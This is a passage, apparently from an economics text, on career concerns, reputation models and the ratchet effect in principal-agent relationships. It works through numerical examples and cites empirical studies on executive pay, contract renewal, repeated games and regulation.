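b₁ = 1/(1 + rc″V₁) − (1 − b₂)φ − rc″b₂σ_θ²/(1 + rc″V₁)

where V₁ = σ_θ² + σ_ε² is the variance of the first result.

For example, let both variances and c″ equal 1, and let r be 0.5. The best bonus rate in the second period is 0.571. In the first period it is 0.500 − 0.214 − 0.143 = 0.143. Three things push it down:

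- Employers know less about the agent's ability at first, so his results are riskier. This alone would lower the rate from 0.571 to 0.500.
- Career concerns already provide an incentive of 0.214.
- Low ability would hurt the agent's pay in both periods. He wants some insurance against this, which lowers the rate by another 0.143.

Together, these effects can make the bonus negative. If r is 1, the best first-period bonus rate is −0.1, so the employer pays slightly less after a good result.

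If the agent is risk-neutral, the best bonus rate is 1 in both periods. He then receives the full value of his output, so his reputation does not affect his pay and he has no career concerns. In this model, career concerns therefore motivate the agent only because risk aversion keeps the second-period bonus rate below 1.

### Evidence from executive pay

The model predicts that, over a longer career, explicit incentives are strongest near retirement, when career concerns are weakest. Gibbons and Murphy found support for this in the relation between chief executives' pay and their companies' stock-market performance. *Incentives and Careers in Organizations* (Gibbons 1996) reports that Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner found a similar pattern among venture capitalists, who manage funds that invest in young companies.

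These bonuses are small compared with those in the example. Gibbons cites an estimate by Michael Jensen and Murphy that the chief executive of a typical large American company gained at most $3 for each $1,000 he added to shareholders' wealth. Economists disagree about whether that is too little, because even a small share of a very large company exposes an executive to a lot of risk.

Spreading rewards over time could also explain this pattern. A risk-averse executive prefers to receive a reward in installments over several years, as in the contracts with memory. When he has only a year or two left, there are fewer installments, so each has to be larger and his current pay responds more strongly to current results. This would happen even if nobody was still learning about his ability. The evidence from executives therefore fits the career-concerns model but does not rule out this explanation.

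In *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, Murphy and Gibbons (1992) found that spending on research and advertising tended to be highest in chief executives' last years, contradicting a second prediction about departing executives. Murphy and Gibbons had expected chief executives to cut investment in those years, because their pay often depended on accounting profit and they would leave before the returns arrived. They called the result surprising and offered several possible explanations.

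More recent work suggests that stronger career concerns can call for stronger explicit incentives rather than weaker ones. In *Career-risk concerns, information effort, and optimal pay-for-performance sensitivity*, this can happen when managers also spend effort on influencing what others learn about their ability, and care about how much their reputation varies as well as how high it is. Evidence from a large sample of chief executives' pay is consistent with the model.

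### Why more information can weaken effort

In a one-shot contract, extra information cannot hurt the principal, because she commits in advance to how she will use it and can choose to ignore it. Competing employers make no such commitment, so they use whatever helps them predict an agent's future output, even if this weakens his incentive to work.

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, worked out when information helps. In the two-period version of Holmström's model without bonuses, the reward for effort is

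δσ_θ²/(σ_θ² + σ_ε²)

The career reward for effort rises with employers' uncertainty about the agent's ability and falls with noise in his results. With δ at 0.9 and both variances at 1, the reward is 0.45. If employers halve the noise variance by getting better at separating the agent's work from luck, perhaps by comparing his sales with the state of the market, the reward rises to 0.60. If they instead give him an aptitude test that halves the variance of their beliefs about his ability, they judge him more accurately, but the reward falls to 0.30 because they need to learn less from his work.

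Some performance measures get worse when a worker works harder. A machine, for example, wears out faster when it is used more heavily. If employers see only the machine's condition, and able operators tend to keep their machines in better condition, then an operator can seem more able by using his machine less, so he works less than he would if nobody inspected it.

Vague information can also motivate better than precise information. Dewatripont and colleagues give the example of students whose talent is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5. A student who works raises his grade by 1, at a cost between 1/3 and 2/3. His later reward equals the talent employers expect him to have.

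Suppose employers see exact grades and expect no effort. Working then helps only a student with a talent of 0, who can pass for a student with a talent of 1. Since students don't know their own talent, each expects to gain only 1/3 from working, which isn't enough to make them work.

Suppose employers instead see only whether the grade was at least 1, and expect students to work. Everyone who works passes, and employers value a pass at the average talent of 2. A student who slacks fails if his talent is 0, which happens one time in three, and employers then value him at 0. Slacking therefore lowers the value he can expect employers to place on him by 2/3, so he works. The pass mark motivates him because it groups mediocre students with brilliant ones.

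This depends on the gap between 1 and 5. If talent and luck follow smoother distributions, such as the normal, exact grades produce more effort. In general, the effect of precision depends on how effort changes what employers can infer about ability. *Information Design and Career Concerns* (Rodina, 2017) makes this condition central. In the running example, for instance, employers drew a stronger conclusion from a failure when they expected the agent to have worked.

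### Effort just before renewal

An agent on a multi-year contract may care much more about his reputation at some times than at others. *Building Reputation for Contract Renewal* (Iossa and Rey, 2009) opens with the example of a university canteen in Italy. In January 2006, with less than a year left on the contractor's five-year contract, the canteen was serving overcooked pasta. The food improved that November, shortly before the contract expired. The university renewed the contract in December, and by the end of January 2007 the food was as bad as before.

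In one model, a contract lasts two periods, and the agent's pay in the third period depends on how productive employers then expect him to be. His productivity is either high or low and sometimes changes by chance. When it is low, he can pay for an investment, such as hiring a new chef, that makes it high now and more likely to be high next period.

Suppose productivity stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.8, high performance is worth 10 more than low performance, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. In the last period of the contract, investing raises the chance of high productivity in the next period from 0.2 to 0.8. This adds 6 to the agent's expected pay in the next period, which is worth 5.4 today, so he invests if the cost is below 5.4.

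The agent never invests in the first period. If he expects to invest later anyway, the only benefit of investing early is that it lowers the chance he will need to invest later by 0.6. In today's terms, that saves him 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the cost, which is less than the full cost he would incur now. If the cost is above 5.4, he doesn't invest in either period.

Iossa and Rey find that shorter contracts, with more frequent renewals, can weaken an agent's incentive to invest. When a contract is short, the agent expects another renewal soon, with another chance to invest before it, so he has less reason to invest now. A longer contract means fewer investments but a stronger incentive for each one. They find that long contracts are better when investment is expensive, when productivity changes quickly, or when the agent cares little about the future. Short ones are better when an investment has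 lasting effects.

Several industries show the same pattern as the canteen. Iossa and Rey describe Kevin Stiroh's study of professional basketball in the 1980s and 1990s, which found that players performed significantly better in the year before they signed a multi-year contract and worse afterward. They had good reason to try, since scoring one more point per game was associated with over $300,000 more in annual salary. Part of the decline is probably due to luck, though. A player who has a lucky season is more likely to get a long contract, and he will usually be less lucky the next year.

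The evidence from public services is less open to this objection, because contracts there expire on a schedule. Among 25 British passenger rail operators between 1997 and 2000, voluntary investment in trains increased toward the end of their contracts. In France, a comparison of 1,102 local authorities in 2001 found lower water prices where the contract was close to expiring. The French study compared different contracts at a single date, so the authorities with expiring contracts may have differed in other ways.

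## When does a reputation fade, or push the agent to do the wrong thing?

A principal may be unsure how able an agent is and how he will behave when nobody can make him work. Game theorists model the doubt about behavior by supposing that the agent might be a commitment type, who always takes the same action whatever the incentives. An honest type, for example, always works. A strategic agent works only when it benefits him, but he can imitate the honest type. His reputation is the probability that others assign to his being the honest type.

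### How a small doubt sustains effort

Suppose the principal and agent in the running example will work together for exactly 100 periods. Both can see effort, but no court can verify it. In each period the principal can pay 5 in advance for effort, or pay nothing and keep the 6 that an idle agent produces. If she pays, she keeps 11 when he works and 1 when he shirks, so she pays only if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that he will work.

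If the principal knows that the agent is strategic, she never pays him. He would shirk in the last period because he would have no future pay to protect, so she would not pay him then. That means he also has no future pay to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

Now suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that he is honest. By shirking once, a strategic agent would save 4, but he would reveal that he is strategic, and she would never pay him again. There is an equilibrium in which he works in each of the first 93 periods and she pays him every time. In the last seven, he begins to shirk at random, just often enough that the probability she assigns to his being honest reaches one half by the final period if he has kept working. If the relationship lasted 1,000 periods, he would work in the first 993.

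Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved a result of this kind for the prisoner's dilemma, again scaled so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. A player who defects against a cooperator earns a, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets b, which is negative. The principal thinks that with probability q the agent plays tit-for-tat, which means that he starts by cooperating and then copies her previous move. With n periods left, the argument has three steps:

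- If a strategic agent defects after the principal has cooperated, he reveals that he is strategic, and both defect from then on. He earns at most a.
- The principal can cooperate until the agent defects and then defect for good. This earns her n if he plays tit-for-tat and b at worst if he does not, so she can expect at least qn + b.
- If the agent imitates tit-for-tat, his total stays within a − b of hers, so he does nearly as well as she does.

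A strategic agent therefore imitates tit-for-tat whenever more than 2 + (2a − 4b)/q periods remain. If a is 1.5, b is −0.5 and q is 0.01, he does so at least until 502 periods remain, whether the game has 1,000 periods or a million. The bound is loose, and Kreps and colleagues noted that it can allow ten periods of defection where we would expect only one.

Even if the principal knows that the agent is strategic, he still imitates tit-for-tat and she plays along if he is not sure that she knows. But if she merely suspects that he enjoys mutual cooperation, and both know that she does not enjoy it, they defect throughout. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behavior well.

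### What a good name is worth at least

The folk theorems allow equilibria in which nobody ever works, but in 1989 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed that a small chance of the agent being an honest type can rule out such bad outcomes if the agent is patient.

Suppose the agent meets a new principal each period. Each principal offers him either a full job at a wage of 5 or an unpaid trial, which is worth 6 to her however he performs. He decides whether to make the effort, which costs him 4, before he learns which she has offered. Later principals see whether he made the effort. As before, a principal offers the full job only if she thinks he is at least 50% likely to make the effort.

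Suppose the agent decides to work every time. An honest type would certainly have worked, so by Bayes' rule each observation of effort raises his reputation to

new reputation = old reputation ÷ probability the principal gave to effort

If she gave effort less than even odds, his reputation more than doubles. Starting from 0.01, six doublings bring it to 0.64, and a seventh would take it above 1, which is impossible. So at most six principals can offer a trial. Even if they are the first six, the agent's average payoff per period is at least

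−4(1 − δ⁶) + δ⁶ = 5δ⁶ − 4

This payoff is 0.71 when δ is 0.99 and 0.97 when δ is 0.999, and it approaches the 1 he would earn if he could publicly bind himself to work. A strategic agent may act differently in equilibrium, but he never earns less than this, because he can always imitate the honest type. If principals needed to be 80% sure of effort, the same argument would allow up to 20 trials instead of six, and a patient enough agent could still bear them.

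The argument holds only if principals care about just the current period, since a principal who also cared about later periods might hold out for better terms. Every principal must also see what the agent did, including those who did not trust him.

### Why a good name wears out

An agent cannot keep a reputation for acting against his own interest forever if others see only results, which depend partly on luck. *Imperfect monitoring and impermanent reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that observers eventually learn that a strategic agent is strategic, unless he is known for something he would do even without the reputation.

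In the running example, suppose an honest agent succeeds 80% of the time, and observers expect a strategic agent to slack and succeed 30% of the time.

| Reputation before the result | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.97 |

An agent with a reputation of 0.5 has a lot to lose from a failure. At 0.99, observers attribute a failure to bad luck, so he loses little by slacking. But continued slacking shows in his results, and about eight idle periods, on average, lower his reputation from 0.99 to 0.5.

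He could then work for a while to restore it. But he cannot keep this up indefinitely, because observers' beliefs eventually settle as his record grows. Suppose they settled at a level where observers still thought he might be honest. His results would then have to look like an honest agent's, so he would have to be working almost all the time. Observers would expect effort from him whatever his latest result, and he would have no reason to work.

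This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's 1992 extension of their bound to noisy results, because a reputation can take so long to fade that a patient agent's average payoff hardly falls.

### What keeps a reputation alive

Reputations last longer if observers never become too sure of the agent. In a 2001 model by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson, which Wolitzky presents in his lecture notes, a competent firm can choose to work and an inept one cannot. Customers pay what they expect the product to be worth. Occasionally a new owner, who may be competent or inept, takes over without the customers knowing.

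Suppose the chance of a new owner is 10% each period and half of all owners are competent. Customers can then never be more than 95% sure that the firm is competent. With the success rates above, if a firm at that ceiling fails, its reputation starts the next period 12 percentage points lower than it would have after a success. Without new owners, a firm at 99% would lose only 3 points. When owners can change and effort costs the firm little enough, there is an equilibrium in which competent firms always work.

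If ownership never changes, the model has no such equilibrium when the firm's effort depends only on its reputation. A firm with a nearly perfect reputation would slack, and customers would foresee this and pay less. A firm just below that level would then have no reason to improve its reputation, so it would slack too, and the same reasoning applies at each lower level. Early effort survives in Holmström's model because an able agent is worth more than a weak one even when he slacks, whereas here a competent firm that slacks is worth no more than an inept one. Even when ownership can change, effort is not guaranteed, because there is always another equilibrium in which customers expect no effort and the firm makes none.

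Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009), in *Reputation for Quality*, found that lasting quality can be another source of renewal. In their model, a firm's product is either good or bad and stays that way until an occasional shock, such as a new technology, resets its quality. The product then becomes good if the firm was investing at the time. The firm invests when λΔ > c, where λ is the rate at which shocks arrive, Δ is the amount by which having a good product raises the firm's future profits, and c is the cost of investing.

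Everything then depends on how customers find out about quality:

- They may learn from breakthroughs, such as an academic's famous paper. A breakthrough lifts any reputation to the top, so it is worth most to those who start low. Firms with poor reputations invest and firms with excellent ones coast, so reputations rise and fall in cycles.
- They may learn from breakdowns, such as a laptop battery catching fire. A breakdown destroys any reputation, so firms with good names have the most to lose. They keep investing, while firms with poor names give up.

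In the first case, a firm that stops making an effort still has a good product for a while and its price falls only gradually, so the lack of effort at high reputations does not undo effort at lower ones. In support of the second case, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that an eBay seller with one negative review is more likely to get another. That would also happen if some sellers were worse than others.

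Some evidence suggests that firms make less effort once they feel their reputation is safe. Most review sites round ratings to the nearest half star. Hunter (2020) found in *Chasing Stars* that firms take costly steps to keep their rating just above the rounding threshold, and that their incentive to improve weakens as the rating rises further above it.

### When the agent can erase his record

Some online sellers bribe customers to delete bad reviews or threaten to sue them. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) studies a market in which honest sellers always supply good products, while opportunistic sellers can supply bad ones and erase the evidence at a small cost. Buyers see what is left of a seller's record but not how long the seller has been in business.

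Opportunists still have a reason to build a good record, because buyers trust long ones. But if they stay in business long enough, they earn almost nothing from it. Suppose a good product costs 0.5 more to supply than a bad one, erasing the evidence of a bad one costs 0.1, and a seller can earn at most 1.5 per period. With δ at 0.9, all his future earnings are worth at most 15. An opportunist can save 0.4 by supplying a bad product and erasing the evidence, which leaves his record unchanged. He will supply a good one only if a longer record raises his future earnings by at least 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. They can rise by that much only 33 times without exceeding 15, so his record never grows beyond 33 entries.

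Honest sellers have records of 33 entries or fewer only when they are new, but opportunists have them at any age. If sellers stay in business for 10,000 periods on average and 1% are opportunists, about three quarters of the sellers with records this short are opportunists. Buyers therefore distrust short records, and most opportunists give up on building a good reputation from the start. Pei finds that buyers do about as well as if they could tell the two kinds apart, so the opportunists bear nearly all of the loss.

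### The mechanic who is too eager to look honest

In the cases so far, reputation has either encouraged good work or failed to. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that it can also destroy a business that would otherwise do well.

A mechanic serves a different motorist each period. Half of the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. The motorist's payoff is 1 from the right repair, -2 from the wrong one, and 0 if she stays away. Later motorists see which repairs he has made but not what the cars needed. A good mechanic gets the same payoff as his customer. A bad one replaces every engine, which gives his customers an average payoff of -0.5.

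Suppose motorists are 99% sure that the mechanic is good. If he had only one customer, he would repair her car honestly, and she would hire him. With a long line of customers, he has to think about how his repairs look. A bad mechanic replaces twice as many engines as an honest one, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. Motorists hire him only if the probability that he is bad is at most two thirds. After seven replacements in a row, it is 56%. After eight, it is 72%, and motorists stay away.

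Imagine that he has replaced seven engines in a row and the next car needs one too. If he replaces it, he earns 1 and never works again. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 2 along with the motorist, but he proves that he is good, since a bad mechanic never does one. He can then earn 1 in every later period. The tune-up is better for him if

−2 + δ/(1 − δ) > 1

or δ > 0.75. A patient mechanic will therefore do a tune-up whatever the car needs. The eighth motorist can work this out. She expects to lose 0.5 whether he is good or bad, so she stays away.

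Seven replacements are now enough to end his business, so after six he faces the choice he previously faced after seven, and the seventh motorist stays away too. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the first motorist, so nobody ever hires him. This holds even if motorists are 99.99% sure that he is good.

This version assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved himself. Wolitzky explains that without this assumption, some motorists may hire him, but his average payoff still falls to zero as he becomes more patient.

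Fudenberg and Levine's bound does not guarantee the mechanic a good payoff, because a motorist who stays away learns nothing about how he would have repaired her car, so he never gets to show the first few doubters that they were wrong.

### When reputation does harm

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, worked out which features of the story matter:

- Customers can stay away, and if they do, nobody sees how the agent would have acted.
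- They come only if they think the agent is likely enough to do something they want, such as repair cars honestly.
- Whatever he does that attracts them sometimes makes him look bad, as a necessary engine replacement does.
- He can look bad less often by doing something they don't want, such as giving every car a tune-up.

These conditions could also apply to doctors, stockbrokers, and governments deciding whether to ask the International Monetary Fund for help. Letting later customers see how earlier repairs turned out solves the problem only if that information is perfectly accurate.

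The result disappears if enough mechanics are committed to honest repairs. In the example, motorists always hire if more than a third of mechanics are committed to honesty. But if both honest and bad commitment types are rare, the honest ones must be far more common than the bad ones to make a difference. A strategic mechanic who has already made seven replacements still wants to prove that he isn't bad, even if a few other mechanics are committed to honesty.

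Real garages seem to respond to the kind of reputation their customers reward. *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market* reports that California motorists were 30% more likely to return to a garage where their car had passed its emissions test than to one where it had failed. Inspectors therefore have a reason to help cars pass. Unlike the mechanic's customers, these motorists like the distorted result, while other people breathe the exhaust. The market keeps going, but it does a poor job of identifying cars that pollute too much.

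### Do long-lived customers solve the problem?

Ely and Välimäki found that the parties can avoid the loss if customers also care about the future. Suppose one motorist owns a fleet of cars and uses the same mechanic every period. She knows that if she hires him once and he is good, he will do a tune-up to prove it. She expects to lose 0.5 on that repair, but with probability 0.99 she learns that he is good, and he is then worth 1 to her in every later period. With δ at 0.9, her expected gain is −0.5 + 0.99 × 9, or about 8.4. A motorist with one car would bear the same loss, but the later gains would go to other motorists.

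Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, showed that even a long-lived principal may not be patient enough. The agent in their model only wants to keep his job. In one example, he is a scientist who recommends drug trials. Suppose employing him costs the firm 0.1 per period, a success is worth 1 to the firm, and a failure costs it 1. A good scientist has an idea that is certain to work in 20% of periods, an idea with a one in ten chance of working in 50%, and nothing worth trying in the rest. A bad scientist never has an idea that works.

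If the firm knew that the scientist was good, he would not need to prove it and could wait for sure winners, and the firm would earn 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per period. If the firm has any doubt, it will eventually stop employing him if he has no success, so at some point he gets a last chance. He will then recommend a long shot if he has one, because only a success can save his job and a failure leaves him no worse off than recommending nothing.

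With δ at 0.9, a known good scientist is worth 1 to the firm in total. If the firm is 99% sure that he is good, his last chance is worth at most

0.99 × [0.25 × (1 + 0.9 × 1) − 0.45 × 1] − 0.1 = −0.075

In the brackets, 0.25 is the probability that a good scientist produces a success, and 0.45 is the probability that he recommends a long shot that fails. The last chance loses money, so the firm will not give it to the scientist. The chance before it then becomes the last, and so on until the firm never hires him at all. The same calculation is negative at any level of doubt, so being surer that he is good would not help. The proof is harder than this sketch, because a principal who looks ahead might keep the agent on while learning about him very slowly. Deb and colleagues show that she eventually loses too much by doing this.

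In this example, a more patient firm, with δ above about 0.92, would hire the scientist because finding a good one would be worth the cost of the failures. So long-lived customers can prevent the harm, as Ely and Välimäki argued, but how patient they need to be depends on how much failures cost them.

A bonus for success does not help, because it gives the scientist another reason to gamble. A bonus for admitting that he has no good idea would help, but on his last chance he would not believe the firm's promise to pay it, because the firm would be about to let him go. He could instead pay the firm when a project fails, if he has the money.

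Deb and colleagues found a stranger remedy, in which the principal parts even with an agent who has proved himself. If the firm hires the scientist for one period and lets him go whatever happens, he has nothing to gain from gambling. He can recommend only sure winners, and the firm expects to earn 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.098. This works only if the firm lets a successful scientist go even though both would rather continue. Deb and colleagues see this as an argument for term limits, since a politician who cannot run again has less reason to try risky policies to look active.

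### Managers who avoid risk, or seek it

The scientist takes too many risks, but a manager who worries about his career may take too few, as Holmström showed in the paper that introduced the career-concerns model.

Suppose a manager is talented with probability one half, and nobody, including him, knows whether he is. A project succeeds 80% of the time under a talented manager and 40% of the time under an untalented one. Next year employers will pay him 100 times the probability that he is talented. If he proposes no project, they learn nothing and pay him 50. If he proposes one and it succeeds, which happens 60% of the time, they pay him 66.7. If it fails, they pay him 25.

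The manager's expected pay is 50 whether or not he takes on a project, so a project only adds risk for him. If he is at all risk-averse, he will report that he found nothing worth doing, however profitable the project would be for the firm. If he must propose something, he prefers a project whose failure he could blame on circumstances. A fixed salary is not enough to solve this, because other firms will bid for a manager who looks talented, so his pay will still depend on his reputation.

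In a second example, even a manager who doesn't mind risk stops investing. He privately knows how likely the project is to succeed if he is talented. Employers assume that he invests only when the odds are good, so a failure lowers their opinion of his talent more. A manager whose odds are only slightly favorable therefore doesn't invest. Employers then expect even better odds from those who do invest and judge failures more harshly, until nobody invests.

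In 1986, Holmström and Joan Ricart i Costa proposed a contract that protects the manager from bad news about himself. The firm promises never to cut his pay, and to raise it if a success brings him better offers. To cover the cost, it initially pays him less than he is worth. In the example above, suppose his pay must average 50 a year over the two years, which is what he is expected to produce. The firm can then pay him 42.9 in the first year, and in the second the same amount after a failure or 66.7 after a success.

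Investing now gives the agent expected pay of 57.1 in the second year, compared with the 50 that other employers would offer if he proposed nothing. He no longer fears failure, but he may be too eager to invest, because good news about his talent raises his pay while the firm bears the loss from bad news. The firm therefore also has to limit how much he can invest, for example by turning down some projects that look profitable.

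The guarantee relies on a commitment that lasts beyond the current year. Caruana and Celentani (2002), in *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation*, studied how much firms can achieve without that commitment. In their model, managers differ in how well they can predict whether a project will succeed, and each learns his own ability once he starts work. Firms compete for managers with one-year contracts that can depend on results. These contracts remove only part of the distortion. Early in their careers, managers with poor reputations invest too much, those with middling reputations invest too little, and those with very good reputations invest efficiently.

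Firms sometimes have to pay a young manager generously after a poor result, because otherwise he would avoid a decision that is right for the firm but might hurt his reputation. Caruana and Celentani suggest that this could explain golden parachutes, the large payments that some executives receive when they lose their jobs. A binding contract signed at the start of the manager's career would remove the distortion. But the first year's results show whether he is worth more or less than the contract pays, so afterward either he or the firm would want to break it.

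## What happens when good work today raises the standard tomorrow?

An agent gains from looking able when many employers might hire him, but if he will keep dealing with one principal, he may prefer to look less able than he is. Once she knows what he can do, she will demand more of him or pay him less for the same work. Economists call the resulting loss of effort the ratchet effect.

Workers on piece rates knew long before theorists did that good work today could raise the standard tomorrow. In 1931 the sociologist Stanley Mathewson reported on a tire plant where one department had raised its earnings to $12 a day. Management immediately cut the rate, and from then on the workers took care not to earn more than $7, as Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010) recount in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*.

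### An agent who hides his low costs

Suppose that in the running example half of all agents find the work easier than the other half, and only the agent knows which kind he is. He can also make an extra effort, which guarantees success. A court can verify how hard he works, so only his costs are hidden from the principal.

| | Value to the principal | Cost to an ordinary agent | Cost to a low-cost agent |
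|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Effort | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Extra effort | 20 | 9 | 4 |

Extra effort adds 4 to the value of the work. It adds 2 to a low-cost agent's costs and 5 to an ordinary agent's, so it is efficient only for the low-cost agent.

If the principal and agent contract only once, her best offer is 4 for effort and 6 for extra effort. An ordinary agent takes the 4 and breaks even. A low-cost agent could take the 4 and come out 2 ahead, so he will make the extra effort only if that also leaves him 2. The principal earns 12 from an ordinary agent and 14 from a low-cost one, or 13 on average. She could eliminate the low-cost agent's surplus, known as rent, by paying 4 for extra effort and nothing for anything less, but then ordinary agents would make no effort and her average earnings would fall to 11.

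Now suppose she will hire the same agent for a second job of the same length, without discounting, and cannot commit to its terms in advance. If he makes the extra effort in the first job, she learns that his costs are low. She will then offer him 4 for extra effort in the second job, so he loses his rent of 2. If he makes only the ordinary effort, he keeps 2 in each job. At the one-shot pay of 6, he therefore earns 4 in total by hiding his costs, compared with 2 if he reveals them.

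To get the extra effort in the first job, the principal has to pay 8 instead of 6, which doubles the bonus over ordinary effort from 2 to 4. She gets the extra 2 back in the second job, so in this case the ratchet effect changes only the timing of the agent's rent.

### Taking the money and leaving

A problem arises when the future matters more. Suppose the second job is twice as long as the first, which doubles every value and cost. The low-cost agent now has a future rent of 4 to protect, so the principal must pay him 10 for extra effort in the first job. But extra effort costs an ordinary agent only 9, so he will make it once and keep the profit of 1. The principal will then think his costs are low and offer him terms he cannot accept, and he will leave.

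The principal cannot solve this by paying more for ordinary effort. Each dollar she adds to that payment gives the low-cost agent a dollar more reason to hide his low costs, so she has to add a dollar to the pay for extra effort too. That higher pay leaves the ordinary agent as tempted to claim it as before. No pair of payments will get both kinds of agent to work and reveal which kind they are.

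The principal could pay nothing for ordinary effort in the first job. A low-cost agent who pretended to be ordinary would then earn nothing until the second job, so an offer of 8 would be enough to get him to reveal his low cost, and an ordinary agent would not take it. But she would lose the ordinary agents' work in the first job. She does better to let everyone make the ordinary effort, even though she then learns nothing about their costs.

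| Second job twice as long | Principal's average total | Low-cost agent's total | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal commits to the one-shot terms for both jobs | 39 | 6 | 42 |
| No commitment; she pays 4 for effort in the first job | 38 | 6 | 41 |
| No commitment; she pays only for extra effort in the first job | 37 | 4 | 39 |

### How much does early revelation cost?

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies a central planner who pays a factory a bonus for each unit of output. The factory has either high or low productivity, and the planner resets the bonus after one period.

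A productive factory that holds back output loses some of its bonus now but keeps a rent later. A higher bonus makes holding back more expensive. In their example, producing y costs a factory with productivity θ an amount proportional to y²/θ. Let b* be the bonus the planner would pay if she knew the factory's productivity, and let θ_H and θ_L be the two possible levels. A productive factory reveals itself in the first period only if the bonus is at least

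b* × √(δθ_H/(θ_H − θ_L))

With δ at 0.9, the planner has to pay 1.34 times the one-shot bonus b* to get productive factories to reveal themselves if they are twice as productive as unproductive ones, and 3.15 times b* if they are only 10% more productive. For bonuses between b* and these amounts, productive factories sometimes hide their productivity and sometimes do not. In a single period she would never pay more than b*. When the factories differ by only 10%, she is better off letting them produce the same amount, because learning which is which would gain her little. When the future counts for little, the one-shot bonus is enough.

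Getting firms to reveal their costs is even harder when there are more than two possible cost levels. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) let a regulated firm's costs fall anywhere in a range and proved that no first-period payment scheme, however generous, leads every firm to reveal its costs.

To see why, suppose two firms' underlying costs differ by 0.01. If the lower-cost firm imitates the other, it loses almost nothing in the first period, because a small step away from its best choice reduces its profit by an amount proportional to 0.01 squared. In the second period it gains 0.01, because the regulator overestimates its costs by that much. The regulator therefore has to pay the lower-cost firm about 0.01 to be honest. But that payment attracts the higher-cost firm, which also loses almost nothing by a small imitation. It can take the money and quit before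 the second period at no loss, because a regulator who knew its true costs would have left it no profit.

At best, the regulator can sort firms into broad groups. If effort e costs a firm αe²/2, any two groups' cost levels must be at least δ/α apart. Laffont and Tirole found that when the range of possible costs is narrow, the regulator must either give almost every firm the same target or use a complicated scheme in which firms choose at random. Under a single target, the most efficient firms put in little effort, while the least efficient can work harder than they would if the regulator knew their costs.

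### When neither side knows how hard the job is

So far, the agent has known his costs from the start. But when a firm installs new equipment, the agent may know as little as the principal about how much it can produce. He can still gain by misleading her, because only he knows how hard he tried.

Suppose a job in the running example is equally likely to be easy or hard. An easy job succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent works and 0.4 if he does not. For a hard job, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.3, and effort adds 0.5 in both cases, so the one-shot bonus is still 8. Both parties are risk-neutral and the agent has money, so each period the principal sets the fixed part of his pay so that she expects him to break even.

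If the principal expects the agent to work, she puts the probability that the job is easy at 0.56 after a success and 0.25 after a failure. An agent who secretly shirks fails more often, and she attributes the failures to a hard job. Her estimate then averages 0.344, while his stays at 0.5 because he knows he shirked. As a result, she offers too generous a fixed payment in the second period. An easy job pays him 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 more than a hard one, so he gains an average of 1.6 × 0.156 = 0.25 from her mistake. To stop him from shirking, she has to raise the first bonus from 8 to 8.5.

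Bhaskar and Mailath (2018), in *The Curse of Long Horizons*, studied what happens as such a relationship gets longer. In the example, each additional period adds 0.5 to the first bonus:

| Length of the relationship | First-period bonus |
|---|---|
| 1 period | 8 |
| 2 periods | 8.5 |
| 10 periods | 12.5 |
| 50 periods | 32.5 |

The pressure to raise earlier bonuses does not level off, even though the principal's mistake about the job's difficulty shrinks as results accumulate. Larger bonuses in later periods widen the difference in pay between an easy job and a hard one, so a given mistake is worth more to the agent, and the principal has to raise the earlier bonuses further.

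A risk-neutral agent with enough money can accept any of these bonuses. A risk-averse agent needs compensation for the risk, and Bhaskar and Mailath show that the expected wage rises at least in proportion to the length of the relationship. With logarithmic utility, it rises exponentially. So the principal will not try to get effort in every period of a long enough relationship. Under Radner's reviews, by contrast, a longer relationship made effort cheaper to sustain.

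It is hard to predict when the principal should ask for effort. In one example, a new principal hires the agent each period. If the first principal thinks the job is easy with probability 0.65, she pays for effort when the agent's working life is one, two or four periods long, but not when it is three or five. The agent can profit from misleading a principal only if later principals will pay for effort, so the first principal's decision depends on theirs.

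### Promises, transfers and outside offers

A principal who could commit to future terms would solve the hidden-cost problem. Laffont and Tirole note that she would offer the same scheme twice, in effect promising not to use what she learns. In the example with the longer second job, this raises her total from 38 to 39. The promise in that example would also survive renegotiation, because each kind of agent already does the efficient amount of work and no change would help both parties. But she may be unable to make such a promise, since one administration cannot bind the next, and a firm can hardly fix the pay for tasks and machines that do not exist yet.

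Commitment helps less when both sides are learning about the job. Suppose the principal fixes the second period's terms in advance, and the agent binds himself to stay. Her beliefs no longer affect his pay, so he cannot gain by misleading her. But news about the job now changes how much he can expect to gain under the fixed terms. He can expect to gain 0.1 in the second period after a first success and to lose 0.4 after a failure. This gap of 0.5 equals the amount she had to add to the bonus, so he faces as much risk as before. Bhaskar (2012) found a similar limit in *Dynamic Moral Hazard, Learning and Belief Manipulation*. Under some patterns of evidence, a long contract's only advantage is that it spreads the agent's consumption better over time.

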